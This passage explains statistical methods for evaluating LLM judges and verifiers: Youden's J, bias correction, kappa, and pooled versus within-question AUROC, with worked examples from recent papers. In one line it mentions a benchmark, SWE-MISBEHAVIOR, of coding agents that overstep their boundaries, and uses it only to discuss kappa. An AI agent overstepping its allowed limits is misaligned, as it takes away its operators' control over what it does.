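| Verifier | F1 (published) | TPR (published as recall) | FPR (derived) | J (derived) |
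| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.075 | 0.912 |
| gte-reranker-modernbert-base | 0.959 | 0.938 | 0.084 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.888 | 0.819 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.122 | 0.604 |
| gte-modernbert-base | 0.758 | 0.629 | 0.145 | 0.484 |
| Always "correct" (derived) | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

F1 and J rank all 11 scoring models in the same order. The rankings differ only in where they place a verifier that accepts every response, which would come fifth out of 12 on F1 and last on J. The J of gte-modernbert-base is about halfway between chance and a perfect score, and the model's main fault is that it rejects 37% of correct responses.

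### The case for J when comparing models

Collot and colleagues argue for J because it is the share of a true difference between models that survives in the measured results, as in the earlier example of a 20-point gap that shrank to 14. In general, if a model's true success rate is x, the measured rate is

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x.

If a verifier has the same error rates on two models, subtracting one model's measured rate from the other's cancels FPR and leaves J times the true difference. This also holds if x is the rate of something undesirable, such as safety violations.

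Evaluators comparing verifiers want a measure that does not depend on prevalence, treats both classes alike, and keeps its meaning when the positive and negative labels are swapped. Precision depends on prevalence and changes meaning when the labels are swapped. F1 has both problems and also ignores true negatives. TPR and FPR together meet the requirements, but they may not show which of two verifiers is better when one has a higher TPR and the other a lower FPR.

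Collot and colleagues give two cases from their own work, each with 1,000 labeled responses. The positive class is violations in the first case, which is the one from the section on chance values:

| Judge | Positives found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1, Judge A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Case 1, Judge B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
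| Case 1, always negative | 0 of 83 | 0 of 917 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2, Judge A | 50 of 200 | 20 of 800 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.225 |
| Case 2, Judge B | 40 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Case 2, always negative | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, F1 sides with accuracy in favoring Judge B, and J favors Judge A. In case 2, only accuracy favors Judge B.

Collot and colleagues consider Judge A the better choice in both cases. However, a measured gap between models is useful only if it stands out from sampling noise, and a judge that flags more responses usually has noisier results. For small differences between models, the number of responses needed is proportional to y(1 − y)/J². In case 2, at a prevalence of 20%, Judge B would need about a quarter fewer responses than Judge A, despite its lower J. In case 1, at 8.3%, the two judges would need almost the same number.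 J measures how much of a true difference between models appears in the measured gap, but the best judge for ranking models also depends on the number of responses and how common the behavior is.

Collot and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges, whose TPR and FPR were random numbers between 0 and 1. The best judge was the one whose measured rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. Each measure then chose a judge using a separate labeled set:

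| Measure used to choose | Chose the best judge | Rescaled (chance 1/3) | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.63 | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.56 | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.51 | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.43 | 0.094 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The advantage of balanced accuracy grew when violations were rare. The loss from using accuracy was more than twice as large on labeled sets with very few violations as on balanced sets.

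The paper is inconsistent about the setup. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labeled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. According to the main text, choosing by accuracy or F1 also causes 30–50% more ranking error than choosing by balanced accuracy, but in the table the loss is twice as large for accuracy and nearly three times as large for F1.

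The simulated judges also have random rates, so half of them are worse than chance, unlike the judges most people choose between. The order of the four measures is plausible because it follows from the argument about J, but the size of the differences may not carry over to a choice among three good judges.

### Correcting a measured rate

If TPR and FPR are known, the equation for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

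x = (y − FPR)/J.

For the verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, a measured rate of 76% becomes (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70 = 80%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when an uncorrected rate is too high or too low. False acceptances raise the rate and false rejections lower it. These errors cancel when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 67% for this verifier. The uncorrected rate is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it, so the gap between weak and strong models looks smaller than it is.

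Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the measured rate. An error of 2 points becomes about 3 points at a J of 0.7, 10 points at 0.2 and 20 points at 0.1. At a J of 0, the measured rate is the same for every model, so the true rate cannot be recovered. If J is small, random errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR can push the corrected rate below 0% or above 100%.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

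[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/W + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R]/J²,

where n is the number of unlabeled test responses, and R and W are the numbers of right and wrong responses in the labeled set. Running the verifier on more test responses shrinks only the first term.

Suppose the 200 responses in the example, 160 right and 40 wrong, are the labeled set, and the verifier then judges a very large number of new responses from the same model. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is about ±6.4 points. If the labeled responses are a random sample of the model's output, the share of them that is right has an interval of only ±5.5 points, so the labels alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected rate.

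PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the share of labeled responses that are right and adjusts it by part of the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates on the new and the labeled responses. With the best adjustment, the interval in the example would be about ±4.2 points. As J approaches 0, so does the adjustment, so an uninformative verifier does little harm to the estimate.

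The correction is more attractive when the labeled responses come from elsewhere, such as older models. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of right responses differs between the labeled set and the test, as long as TPR and FPR stay the same. They also recommend choosing how many right and wrong responses to label. With 200 labels for this verifier, the best split is about 150 right and 50 wrong if the model being tested is right 80% of the time, and about 30 right and 170 wrong if it is right 20% of the time.

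*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4, which decided whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others, for a J of 0.84. The correction would change a measured rate of 5% to about 2.2%, or to 3.4% if GPT-5.4 had wrongly accepted one fewer pair. A good J is not enough to make the corrected rate reliable for rare events, because that rate depends on an FPR estimated from a handful of mistakes.

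### When error rates differ between models

Both the correction and the argument for J assume that a verifier makes errors at the same rates on every model. If the rates differ, equally accurate models can get different scores. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and a verifier has a TPR of 0.90 on both. If its FPR is 0.20 on one and 0.40 on the other, the models' measured accuracies are 62% and 70%. A language-model judge's error rates might differ between models if one model writes more persuasive wrong answers, or if the judge favors responses from its own model family, a bias that Collot and colleagues mention as a limit of their analysis.

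Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. The other judge, Mistral Large, had 0.09 and 0.38.

Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on biology. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the estimates were:

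| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The raw verdicts rank the worse model higher, and correcting them with shared error rates nearly doubles the mistake. Estimating the rates separately removes the false certainty, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranks the models correctly but estimates the gap between them at almost three times its true size.

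On mathematics questions, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the differences in J between the two models were not statistically significant. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but correcting both with the same error rates gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded 0. Shared error rates can therefore mislead even when the difference in J is not significant, particularly when the models' accuracies are close.

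Fiedler recommends reporting TPR, specificity (1 − FPR) and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. This requires labels for every model, which is much of the work that shared error rates are meant to avoid. Researchers with labels for only one model can still report the raw rates, but they have little basis for saying that a small gap between models is real.

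### Cohen's kappa and its dependence on prevalence

Cohen's kappa applies the rescaling formula to the agreement between two sets of labels:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the verifier's labels would match the true labels if the two were unrelated but each kept its own share of positives. In the 200-response example, 80% of responses are right and the verifier accepts 76%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.656. Observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65.

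Kappa changes with prevalence even when TPR and FPR stay the same. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has an accuracy of 0.9 and a J of 0.8 at any prevalence. Its kappa is 0.80 when half the responses are positive, but 0.43 when 5% are. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for this reason. They also argue that it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a verifier should be compared with the truth.

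The relationship between the two measures shows where the change comes from. If p is the prevalence and a is the share of responses that the verifier marks positive, then

κ = J × 2p(1 − p)/(p + a − 2pa).

When a equals p, kappa equals J. At a prevalence of 5%, the verifier above marks 14% of responses positive, and about two thirds of those are false alarms. These false alarms lower kappa, but J stays the same. J is therefore the better choice for comparing two verifiers on datasets with different prevalence, though someone who has to act on every flag may well prefer kappa.

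Kappa also makes sense when neither set of labels is the truth, such as when two people or two judges label the same responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses kappa and a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, to compare judges. The paper also reports raw agreement, because nearly all labels in safety tests can be "no", and kappa may then be low even when the judges usually agree.

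This combination of high agreement and low kappa is called the kappa paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, uses it to explain some very low scores. As a judge, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types.

Rare violations can bring kappa close to 0, but rarity alone cannot make it negative, because kappa and J always have the same sign. Suppose a person finds one violation in 100 responses, and the judge misses it and flags a different response. They agree on 98 of the 100, but kappa and J are both about −0.01. This is weak evidence that the judge is bad, since it rests on one violation, but the 98% agreement is no evidence that the judge is good.

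*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses deliberately skewed labeled sets and avoids the paradox by reporting raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus 1, which treats chance agreement as 50% regardless of prevalence. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is small when one label dominates.

Both alternatives give high scores to a constant verdict. At a prevalence of 5%, always answering "negative" gets a PABAK of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.95. The verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 scores lower, at 0.80 and 0.88. A high score on either measure means that two sets of labels usually match, but on skewed data it does not mean that the verifier can find the rare class.

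### Why exact match and kappa differ so much on MT-Bench

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) argue that kappa should be the main figure for any judge. They tested 21 language models on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people compared pairs of chatbot responses, the judges' exact match with the human labels averaged 38.6 points higher than their kappa. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, and 10.2 points on RewardBench.

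Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which they say raise chance agreement. But three balanced labels give a lower chance agreement than two, about one third compared with one half. With three, an exact match of 0.85 would correspond to a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.78. With two, kappa would be 0.70. They report a kappa of about 0.48, which would require a chance agreement of about 0.71.

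More likely, the two measures differ because they cover different comparisons. Exact match excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call 20% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between A and B. A judge that never answers "tie" and agrees with people on 85% of the other comparisons has an exact match of 0.85. Over all comparisons, its agreement is 0.68 and chance agreement is 0.40, so kappa is 0.47. This is close to the value in the paper, and most of the gap between exact match and kappa comes from the ties rather than from chance agreement.

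The RewardBench results fit the usual formula much better. With two balanced labels, kappa is lower than exact match by the share of verdicts that are wrong. The judges were wrong about 9% of the time on average, so kappa should be about 9 points lower than exact match, which is close to the actual gap of 10.2 points.

RewardBench's standard setup for language-model judges always puts the better response first. Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, so kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

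The study also separates consistency from correctness. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent but, with the order randomized, right half the time. Repeating a test can therefore show that a verifier is stable, but not that it performs above chance.

### When one kind of error costs more

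Every single-number measure implicitly weights one kind of error against the other. In Collot and colleagues' case 1, Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B misses 36 and raises 69. Judge A therefore catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

Judge B has the higher accuracy, which weights the two errors equally. Judge A has the higher J, which divides misses by the 83 violations and false alarms by the 917 other responses, so one miss counts as much as about 11 false alarms. A team that knows how serious each error is for its own use can weight the error counts directly. If a missed violation is as bad as three false alarms, Judge B is better despite its lower J. This comparison should use the prevalence of violations expected in practice,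 which may differ from that in the labeled set.

Collot and colleagues accept that one summary figure is not enough for high-stakes uses, and recommend also checking TPR and FPR. A safety team may need a very high TPR for violations and be willing to review many false alarms. Someone selecting answers for training may prefer to reject many correct answers if that keeps wrong ones out.

TPR also affects how to interpret a result of zero. If a judge's TPR is known, a result of zero limits how high the true failure rate is likely to be. With a TPR of 0.2, no flags in 1,000 independent conversation turns would put the true failure rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored conversations with transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the types of failure. The paper argues that when such a judge reports no failures, the result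 gives no information about the true failure rate without human labels. This is too strong if the judge's TPR is known, but the paper's one-in-five figure is a share of failure types, not of individual failures. If the judge never detects the most common type, it could report zero indefinitely while failures continue.

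## Separating answers to the same question from separating easy and hard questions

A verifier can get a high AUROC on responses pooled across questions without reading any of them. If it recognizes easy questions and gives every answer to them a high score, most of its high scores go to right answers, because easy questions get mostly right answers. But it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

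Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a small example. Two questions have ten responses each. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is right and all ten score 0. Together there are ten right and ten wrong responses, which make 100 pairs:

| Right response to | Wrong response to | Pairs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
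| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Right response scores higher |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong response scores higher |
| Either question | The same question | 18 | Tie |

Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9. Within each question, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Such a verifier would be useless for comparing models, even with a high J. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one, which gives a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 and a J of 0.8 on the first model. Suppose a second model always gets the easy question right and gets the hard one right 40% of the time. Its true success rate is 70%, against 50% for the first model. If the verifier had the same error rates on both models, the measured gap would be 16 points. The measured gap is 0, because the verifier accepts exactly half of each model's responses.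 On the second model, its TPR is 0.71 and its FPR is 0.

### Splitting the pooled AUROC in two

AUROC is an average over pairs, and the two responses in a pair either answer the same question or they don't. Therefore

pooled AUROC = w × same-question AUROC + (1 − w) × different-question AUROC,

where w is the share of right-wrong pairs that answer the same question. In the example, w is 0.18, the same-question AUROC is 0.5 and the different-question AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The weighted average is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

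In real datasets w is tiny. Suppose there are Q questions with n responses each, and a share r of the responses to a given question are right. That question has n²r(1 − r) same-question pairs. If p is the share of right responses in the whole dataset, there are n²Q²p(1 − p) pairs in total. Adding up the same-question pairs and dividing by the total gives

w = (1/Q) × (1 − V/(p(1 − p))),

where V is the variance of r across questions. The number of responses per question cancels out, so collecting more of them does not raise w. It can never be more than 1/Q, and it is lower still when some questions are much harder than others.

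Huang and colleagues' process reward model had a pooled AUROC of 0.81 on 504 answers to each of 210 questions. At most one in 210 of the right-wrong pairs compared answers to the same question, so the 0.81 barely measures how well the model chooses among such answers.

The same thing happens with monitors that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analyzed 67,074 runs of one coding agent on 6,306 tasks and found a w of 0.000034. If a monitor's same-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.00002.

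When a dataset has only one response per question, w is 0 and the same-question AUROC is undefined. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that difficulty alone could produce any pooled AUROC in such a dataset. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives a formula for the highest AUROC a verifier can reach when it receives only one part of its input. If that part is the question, the maximum is below 1 only when some question has both right and wrong responses. With one response per question, a verifier that receives only the question could therefore, in principle, reach an AUROC of 1.

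### How well a model's certainty separates its answers

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the pooled AUROC for token-level certainty, which many methods use as a low-compute substitute for a verifier. Certainty is high when a few possible next tokens get most of the model's probability. One measure of it, the logit gap, is the difference between the raw scores of the most probable token and the twentieth most probable. Zhou and colleagues averaged four such measures over each response.

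They tested five open-weight reasoning models on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025, with 30 questions each, and on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question 512 times. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Certainty measure | Same-question AUROC | Different-question AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
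| Logit gap | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Maximum log probability | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

On average, 99.05% of the right-wrong pairs consist of answers to different questions, so the last two columns are almost identical. Maximum log probability has a pooled AUROC of 0.70, but it does hardly better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

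Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two models. With the logit gap, Gemma 4-26B has a higher pooled AUROC than GPT-OSS-20B (0.763 against 0.684) but a lower same-question AUROC (0.498 against 0.526). *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals when researchers pool parts of a benchmark that differ in difficulty, and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

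The gap between the two abilities depends partly on which questions are in the test. Zhou and colleagues also computed a C-Index, the fraction of question pairs with different success rates in which the question with the higher rate also has the higher average certainty. It was 0.740 for the logit gap, compared with a within-question AUROC of 0.615 when every question counts equally. But only 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question had both right and wrong responses. In the others, the model was always right or always wrong. These count toward the C-Index but not the within-question AUROC, and they are probably the easiest to rank because they are at the extremes of difficulty.

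When Zhou and colleagues kept only the 865 mixed combinations, the C-Index fell to 0.666. Its difference from the within-question AUROC shrank from 0.125 to 0.051, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.112. The overall interval also included 0 for self-certainty, but not for the other two measures. For Gemma 4-26B, the order reversed on all four measures, though every interval included 0. The evidence for certainty's advantage at ranking questions is therefore weaker than the full results suggest. Its weakness within questions is unaffected, because the within-question AUROC already used only mixed questions.

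### How to weight the questions

The logit gap has a same-question AUROC of 0.583 in the table and a within-question AUROC of 0.615 in the comparison with the C-Index. Both figures come from the same responses, but the first counts every pair equally, while the second is the average of the AUROCs for each question.

Suppose one question has five right responses, five wrong responses and an AUROC of 0.5, and another has nine right responses, one wrong response and an AUROC of 1. The first question has 25 pairs of one right and one wrong response, and the second has nine.

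| Weighting | Calculation | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By number of pairs | (25 × 0.5 + 9 × 1)/34 | 0.63 |
| Equal for each question | (0.5 + 1)/2 | 0.75 |
| By number of wrong responses | (5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/6 | 0.58 |

Weighting by pairs gives more weight to questions whose answers split evenly between right and wrong. Zhou and colleagues get a higher figure when they weight questions equally, so certainty must separate right from wrong answers better on questions where one or the other is rare. For Gemma 4-26B, switching from pair weighting to equal weighting raises the logit gap's score from 0.498, about chance, to 0.568.

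The pair-weighted average is the chance of ordering a random same-question pair correctly, while the equal-weighted average describes a typical mixed question. Equal weighting is noisier because a question with one wrong response in 512 counts as much as one with 256. At chance, the standard deviation of a question's AUROC is about 0.29 with one wrong response and 0.03 with 256.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) introduced the pair-weighted measure under the name Within-Question Discrimination. The paper motivates it with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones, whatever it answers. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they do not distinguish between answers to the same question.

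The contrast also appeared in their experiments with nine models and four datasets. Of four methods, asking a model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error after rescaling (0.005) but also the lowest Within-Question Discrimination (52.2%). Using the probability that the model assigned to a rating of 1 gave a larger calibration error (0.030) and the highest discrimination (62.3%).

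The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a constant score would get 0 instead of 0.5. Ratings of 0 or 1 often tie, and 52.2% would be surprisingly high if every tie counted as a failure, so the actual calculation may have given ties half credit. Anyone who reuses the formula would need to add the half credit, because otherwise the chance value depends on how often scores tie.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the equal-weighted average instead. The existing confidence scores it tests often stay near 0.5 on harder model-benchmark combinations and reach about 0.7 only on some easier ones.

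### Baselines that never read the response

To find out how much of a pooled AUROC could come from difficulty alone, Bulut scored each response by the share of the other responses to the same problem that were correct. This leave-one-out pass rate does not use the text of the question or the response. It had a pooled AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. For 92% of the problems, each response's score depended only on whether one other response was correct.

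According to Bulut, published AUROCs for probes that predict correctness from a model's internal activations range from 0.79 to 0.95, so 0.873 is well within that range. The pass rate shows how high a pooled AUROC can be with no information about the response itself. It can't be used as a verifier on new questions because it requires labels for other responses.

Within a single question, the leave-one-out pass rate has an AUROC of exactly 0. Suppose nine of ten responses are right. Each right response scores 0.89, because eight of the other nine are right, and the wrong response scores 1, because all nine others are right. With k responses, a wrong response always scores 1/(k − 1) higher than a right one, because each one's score counts the other response in the pair, and the remaining responses count equally toward both scores.

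This 0 is an artifact of leaving out each response's own label. Reversing the score would seem to give a perfect verifier, but only because the score is computed from the labels. The correct reference value for a score with no information about individual responses is 0.5.

Including each response's own label in the pass rate avoids the artifact but inflates the pooled AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared both methods on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in settings such as retail and telecom, with about four runs per task. The median pooled AUROC was 0.954 with each run's own outcome included and 0.855 without it. They don't recommend using either version of the pass rate as a monitor. Their main analysis uses the leave-one-out rate for the pooled AUROC and the ordinary rate, which is the same for every run of a task, for the within-task AUROC. Another solution is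 to estimate the pass rate from a separate batch of responses, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0.5 without using any response's own label.

A baseline for new questions can use only what is known before the model answers. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trains classifiers on embeddings of the question text to predict whether a particular model will answer correctly. On one set of agent runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a pooled AUROC of 0.826 using only the task's domain and the difficulty tier assigned by the benchmark's creators. That was 0.134 higher than the score of a predictor given the runs themselves.

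They also tested EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failures early. EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any action. Its within-task AUROC at that point was exactly 0.5 because every run of a task still looked the same.

When there is only one response per question, the only control available is a question-only baseline, and the test is whether adding information from the response improves on it. Bulut predicted success from a problem's difficulty level, its topic, some simple statistics of its text and the identity of the model. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems, and adding 15 signals from the first 512 tokens of the response raised it to 0.85. The test had only 33 responses, and the interval for the improvement ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so the signals may have added nothing or helped substantially.

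### A probe that lost its signal within questions

A dataset with many responses per question allows a more direct test. Bulut used 128 mathematics problems with 256 responses each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and rebuilt a published probe that uses the activations at the first four tokens of a response. The probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on eight responses per problem, close to the published 0.84.

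Bulut then evaluated the same probe within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong responses, using all 256 responses to each. The AUROC was 0.496 when weighted by the number of wrong responses and 0.515 when weighted by pairs, and both intervals included 0.5. The pooled and within-question figures come from different sets of responses, so the drop between them is only approximate. Still, the 22 problems contained 94% of the wrong responses, and the within-question result stayed near chance at ten points between the 4th and the 512th token.

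The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the 16th token. Bulut attributes this drop to the activations, which carry information about the question at the start of a response but lose it as the model writes. If so, the probe was mostly measuring how hard the question looked.

The probe had learned from all the problems together, so it might have missed signals that only matter within a problem. Bulut later trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. The average AUROC was again near chance, at 0.476, but three problems had values of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. With shuffled labels, the highest of the 22 values ranged from 0.53 to 0.76, so 0.92 and 0.84 are clearly above what chance would produce, and 0.78 is only slightly above it.

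In the two problems with the strongest signal, wrong responses were typically four to six times shorter than right ones. The model had sometimes answered without reasoning, and the probe could detect this from the first few tokens. These three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 wrong responses, so they made up 4% of an average weighted by wrong responses, compared with 14% if every problem counted equally. Even a within-question average can therefore hide the fact that a verifier works well on a few questions and not at all on the rest.

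Agent monitors show similar variation between models. In a comparison of 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The within-task AUROC also changed with timing, rising from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after 20 on another set of runs.

### When pooling makes a verifier look worse

A pooled AUROC can also be too low. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with an objective that depends only on the difference between the two scores. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change this objective, even if the constant differs between prompts. Training therefore doesn't force scores for different prompts onto a common scale.

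Suppose a reward model scores the right response to one question 5 and the wrong one 4, and for another question scores the right response 2 and the wrong one 1. It orders both pairs correctly, so the within-question AUROC is 1. Pooling the questions lowers AUROC to 0.75, because the wrong response at 4 scores above the right response at 2. The lower figure matters to someone who plans to accept every response above a fixed score, but not to someone who only wants to pick the best answer to each question.

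### When the pooled figure is the right one

A developer may need to decide which questions to send to a stronger model or a human expert, or which to spend more computing time on. A score that separates hard questions from easy ones helps with these decisions, even if it can't separate two answers to the same question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for stated confidence, and asks models how likely they are to answer a question correctly instead of whether a particular response is correct.

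The pooled AUROC also suits a system that gets one response per question and has to decide which ones to trust, because that system compares answers to different questions. The test result applies to that system only if its questions vary in difficulty as much as the test questions, since a score based on difficulty is less useful when difficulty varies less.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an agent with a budget of two million tokens for 500 coding tasks. The agent solved 53 tasks on average when it took them in turn. It solved about 167 when it started with the tasks that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens they required. The simulation assumed that the number of tokens each task required was known in advance, so it somewhat overstates the gain. On runs of a second model, stopping attempts that seemed likely to fail helped only if the monitor had a within-task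 AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

Zhou and colleagues found that certainty over the first 1,000 tokens of a response had a within-question AUROC of 0.500 but a C-Index of 0.723. For each question, they generated responses until 32 had passed a certainty threshold or they had 256 in total. With majority voting, this used 17.6% of the tokens needed to generate 256 responses to every question, and accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. Generating 32 responses to every question used just 12.5% of the tokens and got 78.27%, so adjusting the number of responses to each question's difficulty added less than 0.2 points.

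### Measuring both in practice

The within-question AUROC requires several responses to each question from the same model, each with a trusted label. Only questions with both right and wrong responses contribute to it. If a model gets a question right with probability q, the chance that r responses include both kinds is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, this is 34% with four responses, 65% with ten and 97% with 32. Sampling only a few responses per question leaves out many of the easiest and hardest questions, so a report should state how many questions contributed.

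The next step is to compute the pooled and within-question AUROCs from the same scores and responses. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend also reporting w, so that readers can see how little the within-question part affects the pooled figure. The report should state which weighting it uses, and ideally give both results if pair weighting and equal weighting differ noticeably, as they do for the logit gap. Confidence intervals for either AUROC should come from resampling whole questions.

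Evaluations should compare the verifier's pooled AUROC with that of a question-only baseline, tested on questions it did not see in training. If the verifier scores 0.85 and the baseline scores 0.83, the verifier may have learned little from the responses. It may also have learned to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question without raising the pooled AUROC much, so the within-question AUROC is needed to distinguish the two cases.

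Finally, it helps to plot each mixed question's AUROC along with its numbers of right and wrong responses. Values based on one or two wrong responses will scatter widely by chance, and shuffling the labels within each question shows how widely. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports this kind of distribution for a reward model, using another verifier's verdicts as labels. Across groups with both right and wrong responses, the mean AUROC was 0.79 and the median was 0.92. Since at least half of the groups scored 0.92 or higher, the lower half must have averaged between 0.58 and 0.66.

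## Breaking an average down by subset and type of error

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 responses, half of them right. It works well on open questions but does no better than a coin flip on multiple-choice questions:

| Subset | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Errors | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions | 380 of 400 | 20 of 400 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Multiple choice | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 | 0 |
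| All | 430 of 500 | 70 of 500 | 140 | 0.72 |

A second verifier with a J of 0.72 on both subsets would also make 140 errors, but only 28 of them on multiple-choice questions. Both verifiers have the same overall J, but the first is useless for grading a multiple-choice exam. A two-by-two table for each subset shows the difference.

Results on different subsets can also cancel out. If a verifier has a J of 0.6 on half of the data and −0.6 on the other half, its overall J is 0, as it would be for a coin flip. This could happen if the software used similarities for one question format and distances for another. Correcting the reversed half would raise the overall J to 0.6.

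In both examples, the overall J is the average of the subset values because the subsets have the same prevalence. With unequal prevalence, the overall J can be higher than that of either subset. The verifier that accepted every answer to an easy question and none to a hard one had a J of 0 on each question but 0.8 overall.

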